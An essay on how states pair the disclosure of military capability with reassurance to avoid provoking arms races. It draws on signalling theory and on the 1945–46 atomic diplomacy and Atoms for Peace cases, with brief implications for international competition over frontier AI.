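# Revealing strength together with reassurance: how states have tried to avoid provoking a race, and what it means for frontier AI

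## Why revealing strength can start a race, and what reassurance is meant to add

A state makes a capability disclosure when it deliberately lets a rival learn what it can do, through a statement, a demonstration, data or an inspection. It offers reassurance when it tries, in words or actions, to convince the rival that this strength will not threaten the rival's basic interests. A paired disclosure combines the two, either together or one soon after the other. The United States tried versions of this with the atomic bomb in 1945–46 and with missile defences in the 1980s. The idea has returned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

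A state that reveals a new capability usually hopes to deter rivals from challenging it. Rivals may instead conclude that they have to catch up quickly, before the new capability can harm them. Reassurance is meant to prevent that conclusion, but scholars disagree about whether it can. Some think that a state with no hostile aims can nearly always find a way to show it. Others would rather keep the capability secret, or stay ahead and accept that the rival will worry. Offensive realists, a school of international relations scholars, argue that states must assume the worst about one another because they can never be sure of each other's intentions, which would make a powerful state's assurances worth very little.

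### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes the fear behind such races. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so both may arm even though neither wants a fight. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone but burglars, but Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a fleet of that size could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was half right. The German navy was aimed at Britain, but the Germans knew that Britain could hold their trade and colonies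 hostage in any quarrel.

Jervis explained the logic with Rousseau's story of the Stag Hunt. Several hunters can catch a stag if they all keep to their posts. Each would rather have a share of the stag than a rabbit, but a hunter who suspects that another will chase a rabbit does better to chase one himself, since anyone still at his post then gets nothing. In the arms version of this game, every state most wants mutual restraint and least wants to be disarmed while others arm. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player instead most wants to cheat while the other cooperates. A state that sees a rival grow stronger often cannot tell which of these preferences the rival has.

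Whether a state holds back depends heavily on how much harm it would suffer if a rival exploited its restraint. In the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, the two sides faced the same rival and the same technology but disagreed about how much harm losing the lead would do. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead, while advocates held that if the Russians got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain."

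Officials who do not understand the dilemma make it worse. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson assured the Senate that only a state planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty that created NATO. Anyone who reasons this way will treat a rival's objections or new weapons as proof that it plans aggression. In a 1903 memorandum that Jervis also quotes, the British army considered whether to build a railway towards Seistan, on the Persian–Afghan border. It compared the outcomes if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, but not if neither did, and it favoured building.

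States can also make the opposite mistake and treat an aggressor as merely insecure, as Britain's leaders did in the 1930s when they believed Hitler's grievances were limited and legitimate. Even a sincere government cannot remove doubts about its country's intentions, because it cannot bind its successors.

Jervis's remedies mostly reduce what a rival would lose if it trusts wrongly. Inspection gives warning, though it cannot guarantee that the other side will stay peaceful. Splitting one large bargain into many small ones limits the loss from any single betrayal, which resembles the graduated steps that the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in the early 1960s. A state can also help a rival protect itself. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would both be better off if the Soviets sheltered their missiles against attack, although the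 United States would then be less able to coerce them.

### Why states reveal strength and why they hide it

A state could avoid alarming its rivals by keeping its strength secret, but hidden strength brings no political gain. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal* explains that rivals cannot take a capability into account if they do not know about it. If the state reveals the capability, however, rivals may find ways to blunt it, and some weapons and sensors work only while they remain secret. Green and Long's earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), uses Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* as its example. In the film, the Soviet Union has built a device that will destroy all life on earth in answer to a nuclear attack, but the device deters nobody because the Soviet Union has not yet told anyone about it.

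Most earlier scholarship concluded that states have little reason to reveal clandestine capabilities. Green and Long qualify this conclusion for long peacetime competition, where political effects matter more. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when another could potentially replace it and when it is doubtful that the adversary could counter it. Under those conditions, a state loses relatively little military value by revealing the capability.

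Disclosure carries risks outside that trade-off. In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss the risk that it will help the technology spread. Disclosure can also start a race. If a rival cannot counter a weapon, revealing it is safe in military terms but can be more frightening, and the rival may decide to build its own. Some strategists would welcome that reaction. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken discusses revealing just enough of a capability to make a competitor spend money on countermeasures based on an incomplete understanding of it. Beijing or Washington may suspect that motive behind any announcement, even an honest one.

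### A threat needs a promise

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling showed that coercion requires both disclosure to frighten a rival and reassurance to calm it, though the two can look like opposites. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also believes "And if you stop I won't." Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Schelling gives an example from his own household, where he sometimes relied on the vague threat of his anger to keep one child in order, until another pointed out that "Daddy's mad already."

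The same holds for surprise attack. An enemy who believes that an attack is coming whatever he does has more reason to strike, and to strike sooner. Disclosing a capability without any assurance runs this risk. If the rival expects the stronger state to use its new power against it in any case, the rival gains nothing by holding back and might protect itself by racing.

A state needs to give a more convincing assurance when it asks a rival to halt a programme already under way than when it asks the rival never to begin one. Schelling distinguished deterrence, which keeps an opponent from beginning something, from what he named compellence, which makes an opponent act or stop acting, as in halting a programme. The assurance in a deterrent threat becomes more credible with time, because the opponent stays back and sees that nobody shoots. To compel an opponent to move back a mile, a state must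 also promise not to demand a second mile, and it is hard to show in advance that it will keep that promise.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

An assurance is convincing when it is a costly signal, an act that a hostile state would be less willing to take than a benign one. Cheap talk proves little because a hostile state can make the same statement as easily as a benign one and has every reason to do so. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, stresses that the act must burden a dishonest sender who copies it but need not burden an honest one.

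*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders tie their hands when they commit themselves so publicly that breaking their word would hurt them politically at home. They sink costs when they incur them immediately, for example by mobilising troops. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) observed that these definitions rest on two separate questions: when the state incurs the cost, and whether the cost depends on what the state does later. Combining the possible answers gives four mechanisms, the two new ones being installment costs and reducible costs. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, has since matched all four to measures in AI.

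| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Effect of keeping its word | CSET's examples from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk cost | Now | None: the money is gone | Licensing and registration rules; testing facilities |
| Installment cost | Later, at once or in stages | None: the payments fall due anyway | Sustained verification; accounting for chips in data centres |
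| Reducible cost | Now | It recovers some or all of the price | Investment in more interpretable models |

Real acts mix these kinds of signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilisation both sinks costs and ties hands, because the state pays for it whatever happens and also becomes likelier to win a war. Quek's example is a nuclear base on an ally's soil, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. Installments have their own weakness, since the state may stop paying them.

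Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory, learned that the threat had cost X 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and judged how likely X was to carry it out. All four kinds made the threat more believable at a cost of 10, but only reducible costs did so at a cost of 2. The result for reducible costs is encouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade at low cost, but participants were judging a threat of war between two unnamed countries, and people may react quite differently to a promise of restraint from a known rival.

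The theory of reassurance owes most to Andrew Kydd. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) found that costly signals can reassure if trustworthy players will take larger risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones will. He developed the model in a 2005 book, and Yoder and Haynes (2020) gave it simple payoffs in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. A benign player receives 2 if both sides cooperate, 1 if it alone defects, 0 if both defect and −1 if it alone cooperates. For a hostile player, the first two payoffs are swapped, so it prefers cheating to cooperating.

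Let *t* be the chance that the other side is benign. In a single encounter where hostile players are certain to defect, a benign player expects 2*t* − (1 − *t*) from cooperating and *t* from defecting, so it cooperates only if *t* is at least one half. Two benign players who each put the chance at one third will therefore compete, and both will be worse off. Kydd's solution is to add an earlier round with different stakes. Let *a* be the size of those stakes relative to the main round. A hostile player that defects in the early round reveals its type, while one that cooperates gives up an immediate gain in order to cheat later. Hostile players prefer to defect at once when *a* is at least 2*t*, and benign players accept the risk of cooperating when *a* is no more than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). With *t* at one third, any first round with stakes between two thirds and twice those of the main round will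 separate the two types.

Offensive realists reply that the right stakes seldom exist in practice, because the gesture is either so dangerous that even benign states refuse it or so safe that hostile states make it too. Kydd answers that some range of stakes always works, because only a hostile state gives up something it wants when it passes up a chance to exploit the other side. The formulas support this, but they also show that the range can be narrow when distrust is high. When *t* falls to 0.1, the first round has to be worth between 0.2 and 0.25 of the main one, and a government would find it very hard to judge the stakes that precisely.

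Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory with 321 subjects, nearly all undergraduates, who played for small sums. Benign pairs cooperated most in the main round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd's reasoning implies. Riskier cooperative moves were also better evidence that a player was benign. Benign players made under 60 percent of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. But cooperation fell well short of the prediction. Where the chance of a benign partner was one in three, benign pairs ended in conflict 60 to 80 percent of the time even at intermediate stakes. Offensive realism may describe fairly well how distrustful people behave, even if it is wrong about what rational states must do.

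### Why good intent is harder to prove than resolve

Much of this theory was developed to explain threats, where a state wants a rival to believe it is determined. Yoder argues that proving good intent is systematically harder. A government that means to fight loses nothing by making its threat public, because it will never have to back down. But most promises of restraint disadvantage even a sincere state. Cutting its forces or forgoing an efficient weapon exposes it to third parties, and an arms agreement persuades a rival only if the terms favour the rival. Domestic opinion also does less to make these promises credible. Voters may punish a leader who retreats from a threat, but a hawkish public has little reason to punish one who breaks a promise of restraint made to an adversary. In experiments Yoder cites, leaders are punished less for breaking an assurance than for breaking a threat,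 or not at all.

A state's intentions are harder to judge when its power is growing. A hostile state that is still rising has good reason to behave well for now, because bad behaviour would provoke opposition while opposition can still hurt it. American observers faced this problem in the early 2000s, when China was cooperating with US-led institutions, as it would have done even if its aims had been hostile. Paired disclosures raise the same problem because revealing a new capability shows a rival that the revealing state's power is growing. Past restraint then becomes a poorer guide to future conduct, especially if the rival fears a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all others and keep doing so.

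A rival must also work out which of a state's aims a gesture reveals. States can agree on some matters and clash on others, and those with something to hide will explain their aggression by an aim that matters little to the rival. Germany in the 1930s said its expansion was meant to reunite ethnic Germans. China's claims in the South China Sea could reflect national identity, which matters little to the United States, or a wish to control shipping, which matters a great deal. A concession can mislead in the same way if it concerns something the rival never much feared.

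Yoder concludes that reassurance is still possible when the rival is unsure of the state's aims, when those aims are not too hostile, and when the rival can protect itself in ways that hurt the state. The last condition explains why strong states do not always try to reassure their rivals. A government convinced that its rival cannot catch up, or cannot do any damage by trying, has little to gain from calming it. A threatened rival can also help make signals informative by hedging with some limited opposition whatever the state does, because a hostile state then gains less by pretending to be friendly.

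### A worked example

The two halves of a paired disclosure act on different beliefs, and a small calculation shows how they combine. Suppose that a rival thinks a state hostile with probability 0.5. Falling behind a hostile state would cost the rival 100 times that state's strength, measured from 0 to 1, and falling behind a benign one would cost nothing. Racing costs 30 and removes the harm. The rival therefore races when

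probability of hostility × 100 × believed strength > 30.

If the rival believes the state's strength is 0.4, it expects harm of 0.5 × 100 × 0.4 = 20 and does not race. If a disclosure then raises that belief to 0.9, the expected harm rises to 45 and the rival races, although it has learned nothing bad about the state's intentions.

Suppose the state also sends a signal that 90 percent of benign states and 30 percent of hostile ones would send. Out of 200 states, half of them hostile, 90 benign and 30 hostile states send it, so the chance that a sender is hostile is 30 in 120, or 0.25. The expected harm drops to 22.5, and the rival stays out of the race even though it knows exactly how strong the state is. A statement that both kinds of state make equally often would have left the probability at 0.5 and the expected harm at 45.

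Small changes to the signal undo the result, as the lower rows of the table show.

| Situation | Probability of hostility | Believed strength | Expected harm | Does the rival race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disclosure | 0.50 | 0.4 | 20 | No |
| Disclosure alone | 0.50 | 0.9 | 45 | Yes |
| Disclosure with cheap talk | 0.50 | 0.9 | 45 | Yes |
| Disclosure with the costly signal | 0.25 | 0.9 | 22.5 | No |
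| The same, but 50% of hostile states send the signal | 0.36 | 0.9 | 32 | Yes |
| The same, but only 40% of benign states send it | 0.43 | 0.9 | 39 | Yes |
| The same signal, but the rival starts at 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 51 | Yes |
| The rival looks for the signal and it does not come | 0.88 | 0.9 | 79 | Yes |

At a strength of 0.9, the rival holds back only if it puts the probability of hostility at one third or less. If it starts from even odds, it needs a signal that benign states are at least twice as likely to send as hostile ones. If it starts at 0.8, the ratio has to be at least eight to one. The row in which few benign states send the signal reflects Yoder's point that when restraint is a heavy burden even for benign states, they tend not to show it, and the signal becomes much less informative. The last row shows the risk a government takes if it lets a rival expect a gesture and then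 fails to make it.

The calculation treats strength and intent as separate, but how a state discloses its strength can change a rival's beliefs about both. The rival may take a boast as a sign of hostility and an invitation to inspect as a sign of peaceful intent. The calculation also assumes that disclosure makes the state look stronger, but a rival that had imagined something worse would be relieved. Staying silent may not keep the state in the first row, since spies or the rival's own researchers can raise the rival's estimate of its strength without providing any reassurance.

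Racing does not reliably remove the harm, and the resources it requires are not fixed. The rival may lose the race, or frighten the first state into racing faster, and then both face the same calculation again with larger numbers. The example also includes only one decision, whereas governments and their intentions change over time. The rival has to guess figures such as 90 and 30 percent from what it knows of the other country, and the laboratory results suggest that distrustful people will guess low.

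Finally, the example has only one sender. CSET notes that private companies lead much of the innovation in AI, and that their interests may differ from those of the state where they are headquartered. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may also think about the costs of a signal differently from governments. A rival government may then see a company disclose the capability while the state offers the restraint, and must judge whether the state can guarantee the company's behavior.

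## The atomic bomb, 1945–46: a proposed demonstration, an offer of control and two test explosions

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed that the United States reveal the atomic bomb and offer to renounce it at the same time. A group of American scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, part of the secret Manhattan Project to build the bomb, completed the report on 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first test explosion. The government did not take their advice. It spent much of the next eighteen months trying to combine atomic strength with offers of international control, while the Soviet Union worked on its own bomb.

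### A demonstration with an offer

The seven scientists first asked whether the United States could do without an agreement. They thought secrecy would fail because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts by 1940 and could retrace the American work within a few years. They thought cornering the world's uranium would fail too, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and almost certainly had some. A larger stockpile would not make Americans safe either, because a rival that feared being outgunned might strike first, particularly if it suspected the United States of aggressive intentions.

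The Franck Report predicted that the race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, and estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Carnegie Council (2010), introducing a talk by the historian Michael Gordin, dated the start of the arms race proper to that test.

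Every great power had reason to fear nuclear war, so Franck and colleagues believed that only mistrust stood in the way of an agreement to prevent it. If the United States dropped the bomb on Japan without warning, they argued, other governments would hardly believe that it wanted such weapons abolished. They suggested exploding one in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of all the United Nations. The United States could then tell the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use," and add that it was ready to renounce the bomb's use and work out international supervision with other nations.

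This would have been more than words, because the United States would already have passed up a chance to use the bomb in war. The scientists did not rule out using it against Japan later, if the United Nations and the American public approved. They also thought that no country could stake its existence on another's signature, so international agents at the mines would have to ration uranium ore or account for every pound of it. Any attempt to obstruct the agents would count as ending the agreement.

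This advice was for a government that thought control was possible. They argued that a government that didn't think so should avoid even a demonstration, so that its rivals would enter the race late and without knowing that a bomb would work. They also saw dangers in secrecy. Enough might leak to start the race anyway, and other nations might become more distrustful if they learned of hidden work.

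### The panel's answer and the remark at Potsdam

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to present it to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, but one of Stimson's aides misled Franck, according to the Nuclear Museum. Four days later, the scientific panel of the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to consider the bomb's uses and consequences, gave its own view. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Franck's group had mainly asked what would make a postwar agreement possible, but the panel also had to consider what would make Japan surrender. An explosion on an empty island might have impressed Moscow without making Japan surrender.

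The panel nevertheless recommended that, before using the bomb, the United States tell the Soviet Union, France and China, as well as Britain, that the weapon might soon be ready, and ask how they could all cooperate to make it improve international relations. According to a history of the project by OSTI, the US energy department's scientific information office, the Interim Committee sided with the panel on 21 June. The committee also advised President Truman to mention at the coming Potsdam conference that the United States was preparing to use a new kind of weapon against Japan.

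Truman did so on 24 July, as casually as he could. The State Department's Office of the Historian found no official record of the exchange, so its *Editor's Note* gathers the recollections of Truman and three others. Truman remembered mentioning "a new weapon of unusual destructive force" and thought Stalin showed no special interest. None of the four mentioned any offer to cooperate or reference to atomic energy.

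Stalin already knew a good deal about the American project. Gordin's *How Much Did Stalin Know?* quotes two members of the Soviet delegation about the remark. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, thought Truman wanted to shock them, and Marshal Georgii Zhukov saw an attempt at political blackmail. Zhukov also recalled Stalin telling Molotov that evening that they should talk to Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet bomb project, about speeding up the work. Gordin concludes that Truman appears to have accelerated the Soviet programme. Memoirs are weak evidence for this, and Molotov placed himself in a conversation where nobody else had seen him. But Truman had said enough for a well-informed rival to recognise the bomb, and by all accounts he offered no reassurance.

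### Stimson's memorandum and its critics

By September Stimson thought this way of dealing with Moscow was dangerous. In his 11 September *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he warned against negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip." He thought the Soviets would become more suspicious and put all their effort into a bomb, and that the United States might then never get the agreement it needed. In July he had advised Truman to consider whether it could be safe to share the discovery before the Soviet Union put its proposed constitution into effect. He now believed that Moscow would resent any demand for internal change and that the United States could not wait for such change.

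Stimson wanted Truman to talk to the British and then approach Moscow directly. The United States would offer to stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would impound the bombs it already had if all three promised never to use one without the consent of the others. They might also share the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Stimson admitted that the Soviets might get a bomb a little sooner this way. He accepted this because he expected them to have one within four to twenty years in any case, and he cared more about whether they would then be willing partners. He did not mention inspection, without which Franck's group had thought any agreement worthless.

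The cabinet discussed the question on 21 September, and Truman asked those present for written views. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, Patterson agreed with Stimson completely, and Dean Acheson of the State Department took the same side. James Forrestal, the navy secretary, led the opposition. Stimson had written that trusting a man is the only way to make him trustworthy, but Forrestal argued that the Soviets had to earn trust first and had done nothing to earn it. He compared trying to buy their goodwill with the appeasement of Hitler. The secretaries of the treasury and agriculture and the attorney general also opposed sharing.

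Truman and his secretary of state, James Byrnes, preferred a plan by Vannevar Bush, who had directed American scientific research during the war. Bush wanted to negotiate at the United Nations, which Stimson had advised against. According to OSTI, Byrnes liked this because it put off dealing with the Soviets on substance, but he asked what the United States would do with its bombs in the meantime. Bush and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, suggested voluntarily making bomb material unavailable for weapons without a period of preparation. The United States would explain that it did not want the threat of sudden attack hanging over the world. They thought this step had little downside and might have a good effect on other countries. On 15 November, Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada issued a declaration that called for a UN commission on atomic energy but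 did not include the step.

### The plan for control, and what Baruch changed

Early in 1946 a committee under Acheson, with a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, worked out what the United States should propose to the new commission. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, argued that inspectors could not keep national atomic industries from making bombs. It therefore proposed that an international authority own the uranium and run the dangerous plants, while countries carried on only the safer work. If a government seized a plant on its territory, other governments would have clear warning and some time to respond.

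Under the plan, the United States would have given up its lead. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledged that any system of control would probably end the American monopoly sooner, because the international agency would eventually need American knowledge and some American installations. The United States would release its information in stages. The first disclosures, made while other governments were still debating the plan, would give them what they needed to judge whether it could work. But the report left open when the United States would stop making bombs, and therefore how long the Soviets would have to accept an American monopoly after signing.

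Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch changed it before presenting it on 14 June 1946. *Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes the changes and the anger of Oppenheimer and others, who thought they would wreck the proposal. Baruch wanted the punishment for violations settled well in advance, with no permanent member of the Security Council able to veto it. The United States would keep its small stockpile until the Soviet Union had proved that it was not building a bomb, which would require full inspection of a closed society.

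Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later by proposing the steps in the opposite order. His treaty would ban the use and production of atomic weapons and require states to destroy all existing bombs within three months of its taking effect. States would separately work out how to check compliance.

| Proposal | What would happen to American bombs | How others would check | Penalties |
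|---|---|---|---|
| Stimson, September 1945 | The United States impounds them and stops production once Britain and the Soviet Union accept matching terms | Not specified | Not specified |
| Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Production ends at a stage left open | An international authority owns or runs the dangerous activities | Left to governments, after warning |
| Baruch, June 1946 | The United States gives them up once control is working | The same authority, with explicit and full inspection | Agreed in advance, with no veto |
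| Gromyko, June 1946 | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty's taking effect | Methods to follow | National laws; the veto remains |

Each government wanted the other to take the first large risk. Under Baruch's terms, the Soviets would have opened their territory and given up their own programme while the United States still had bombs. If the arrangement then broke down, the United States would have kept its bombs and learned much more about Soviet industry. Under Gromyko's terms, the United States would have destroyed its atomic weapons before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. Baruch's demand on the veto increased the risk to the Soviet Union, which could expect to be outvoted in the UN of 1946 and relied on its veto for protection.

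Removing the veto would still have left the Americans with an advantage in building bombs. Simon Alexandrov, who ran uranium ore procurement for the Soviet programme, reportedly said that summer that Moscow would never accept Baruch's proposal because it left the Americans with all the plants, materials and experience. Even under the original plan, American scientists would have kept their experience of building bombs. On 30 December the UN commission approved a report that followed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further than the Security Council.

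### Two explosions at Bikini

During these talks, on 1 and 25 July, the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The navy had sought the tests, which it named Operation Crossroads, because air force leaders were claiming that the bomb had made fleets obsolete. Critics immediately worried about how other countries would interpret them. One senator feared a "grandiose display of atomic power," according to the National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016). Truman had postponed the first explosion from 15 May to avoid a clash with the UN discussions, and the new date was seventeen days after Baruch's speech.

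Some of Truman's advisers thought the display would help. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior wartime science official, argued that the Soviets were more likely to agree to control if the United States stayed strong and kept making bombs. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Operation Crossroads* (2025) finds that American leaders knew what effect the display would have.

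Washington tried to offset that effect with openness. The Joint Chiefs of Staff decided to invite foreign reporters before they named a commander for the tests, according to the National WWII Museum's *Operation Crossroads*, though foreign officials were something of an afterthought. The eleven other countries on the UN commission could each send two observers, and the navy stressed that the tests were defensive. But the government kept the bomb's design and the results secret. A Manhattan Project report called Crossroads "the most publicly advertised secret test ever conducted." The observers could see that the bomb worked, which few people doubted after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They did not learn from what they saw how the United States meant to use it, and nothing they saw limited what the country could do.

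Alexandrov, one of the Soviet observers, went on a long tirade on the night after the second test. Paul Galtsoff, a Russian-speaking American biologist who sailed with the observers, read out his diary notes of it in the *Interview with Dr Paul S Galtsoff* (1946). Alexandrov said the whole operation was a show to frighten the Soviets, and that it had failed because the first test was a flop and the second sank only a few ships. Time reported that when the first cloud rose, he had shrugged and said "Not so much." In Moscow, a commentator named Lemin called the tests "atomic diplomacy" and a stimulus to an arms race, according to the contemporary press reports collected in *Operation Crossroads*.

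This is weak evidence of what Stalin thought. Lemin was writing propaganda, and Galtsoff suspected that Alexandrov might be passing a bluff to the American government. In San Francisco, Alexandrov announced that the Soviet Union was further along with its bomb than most people supposed and would invite foreign observers to its own tests, then denied saying so. A better source would be the 110-page report by the physicist Mikhail Meshcheryakov, another observer. Wellerstein (2016), in *Operation Crossroads at 70*, found that it reached Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet project, and that Beria summarised it for Stalin, but the Russian government has released only a summary. Meshcheryakov later helped to plan the first Soviet test, with his experience at Bikini as a credential, so the invitation may also have given Moscow some practical help.

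The two tests used up about a fifth of the American arsenal at the time. That was a large sacrifice, but it did nothing to show good intentions, since a government that planned to intimidate the Soviet Union might have made it just as readily. Washington also kept the size of its stockpile secret, so the observers had no official way of knowing what share the tests had used.

### Could a better offer have prevented the race?

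Stalin had ordered a crash programme before Stimson wrote his memorandum. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) set up a special committee under Beria to direct all work on atomic energy, including the production of a bomb. Stalin gave the special committee its own budget, authority over research and industry, and uranium deposits to exploit as far away as Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. He also told Beria to organise more spying on foreign atomic work.

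Soviet interest in the bomb predated Hiroshima. In September 1942 the State Committee of Defence's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942) told the Academy of Sciences to resume its uranium research and report on whether a bomb was possible. In May 1945, before the first American test, Soviet leaders ordered an increase in uranium production. But the order of August 1945 was on a different scale from the 1942 request for a report, and it came within five weeks of the American test, Truman's remark and the destruction of two cities. American disclosure probably did not start the Soviet programme, but it probably helped turn it into an emergency effort.

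Franck's proposal is the hardest to judge because the United States never tried it. A demonstration on an empty island would have caused less horror than Hiroshima, and the offer to renounce the bomb would have given Stalin a reason to talk. But the demonstration would also have shown him that a bomb worked, which Franck's group considered valuable information for a rival. Stalin was trying to get a bomb before he knew for certain that one would work, and it is difficult to see why proof would have made him stop.

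Stimson's offer came too late to prevent the Soviet programme from starting, and he told Truman of evidence that it might already have begun. Moscow would have had to halt work already under way, so it would have needed the stronger kind of assurance that Schelling described. Stimson offered a halt on both sides, but without inspection neither could have known whether the other was complying.

Stalin did not wait for the UN talks either. On 21 June 1946, two days after Gromyko had proposed to ban the bomb, *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946), signed by Stalin, ordered the design bureau to have a plutonium bomb ready for testing by 1 January 1948 and a uranium bomb by 1 June. This suggests that Gromyko's proposal was at least partly a way of removing the American lead while the Soviets caught up. It does not prove that Stalin would have refused any agreement. A government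 that expected the talks to fail would also have kept working, and the United States was itself still making bombs while Baruch spoke.

Stalin also had reason to doubt that American restraint would last. After the Bikini tests, within about two years of Stimson's memorandum, a Joint Chiefs of Staff evaluation board led by Karl Compton, the president of MIT, recommended that Congress let the president wage preventive war on countries that were acquiring nuclear weapons. Moscow feared that the United States would use its monopoly in this way. The government never adopted the idea, and it kept the board's final report secret until 1975, according to the National Security Archive.

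Wellerstein sees 1946 as a year when many futures still seemed possible. That may be true of relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and a franker approach in 1945 might have made later agreements easier. His view is less convincing for the Soviet bomb itself. Stalin's designers missed his first deadline by nearly twenty months, which suggests that the difficulty of the work slowed them more than any doubt in Moscow about whether to build a bomb.

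## Atoms for Peace, 1953

On 8 December 1953, in his *Atoms for Peace* speech, President Dwight Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly how powerful American nuclear weapons had become. He also proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and bomb material to an international agency, which would put it to civilian use. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in 1949, so it was already in the arms race, which Eisenhower hoped at most to slow. He asked much less of both sides than the Baruch Plan had.

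### The call for candour

In April 1952 the State Department set up a panel on disarmament under Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The panel first urged the Truman administration not to test a hydrogen bomb, but the administration tested one that November. The Eisenhower Library puts the force of the explosion at ten million tons of TNT, compared with 23,000 tons for the Nagasaki bomb.

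American strategists already worried about the day when the Soviet Union would have enough bombs for a knockout blow. NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), a set of lecture notes, traces this concern to NSC 68, a strategy paper of April 1950. In January 1953 Oppenheimer's panel warned that the Soviets would at some point have enough bombs to destroy American civilisation, "no matter how many more we ourselves may have" (quoted in Ira Chernus's *Candor And Korea*). The panel thought the public was complacent about this danger and wanted the government to be candid about it. It expected that a better-informed public would accept higher taxes and sudden changes of policy.

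The new administration liked the idea and saw further uses for it. A committee of the National Security Council hoped that candour would lead Americans to see the atomic bomb as different only in degree from other weapons, which would leave the government freer to use it. In March 1953 Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had agreed that they somehow had to destroy the taboos surrounding atomic weapons.

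C. D. Jackson, Eisenhower's adviser on psychological warfare, took charge of the campaign, called Operation Candor. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Operation Candor Plan to Educate Americans About the Soviet Threat* (1953) summarises a planning memorandum of 22 July, which argued that Americans did not fully understand Soviet power or the dangers of atomic war. According to *Operation Candor*, a press article of the time, the administration planned seven major speeches, and Eisenhower would open the series in early October by revealing secret facts about American and Soviet atomic strength.

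Jackson could not produce a draft that Eisenhower liked. The president complained that the drafts contained only a Soviet attack and an American counterattack, "bang-bang, no hope, no way out at the end," as the blogger johnw recounts in *Drafting the Speech that Would Initiate Operation Candor*. Eisenhower did not want to scare the country to death. He was worried about American listeners, but a state faces the same problem when it reveals its strength to a rival without offering reassurance.

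Eisenhower himself came up with the missing offer, an international pool of atomic material. Jackson (1955) credited him with the idea in a letter to a journalist, and said Eisenhower had put it to Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, in August 1953. Jackson may have been a few weeks off, since Strauss sent the president his comments on nuclear sharing on 17 September. Either way, the administration had been planning the disclosure for months before anyone thought of the offer.

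### What Eisenhower revealed

Eisenhower told the Assembly that he would speak in "the language of atomic warfare," and went on to describe American strength mostly through comparisons.

| Subject | What Eisenhower disclosed | What he left out |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 42 American test explosions since July 1945 | What each one had tested |
| Atomic bombs | More than 25 times as powerful as the first ones | How many there were |
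| Hydrogen weapons | As powerful as millions of tons of TNT | Whether any were ready for use |
| Stockpile | Many times the force of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War, and growing daily | The number of weapons and the amount of bomb material |
| Forces | One air group could carry more destructive power than all the bombs that fell on Britain in that war; all four services could use atomic weapons | Where the weapons were and how the services would use them |
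| Soviet Union | A series of test explosions, at least one of them involving thermonuclear reactions | How many bombs it had |

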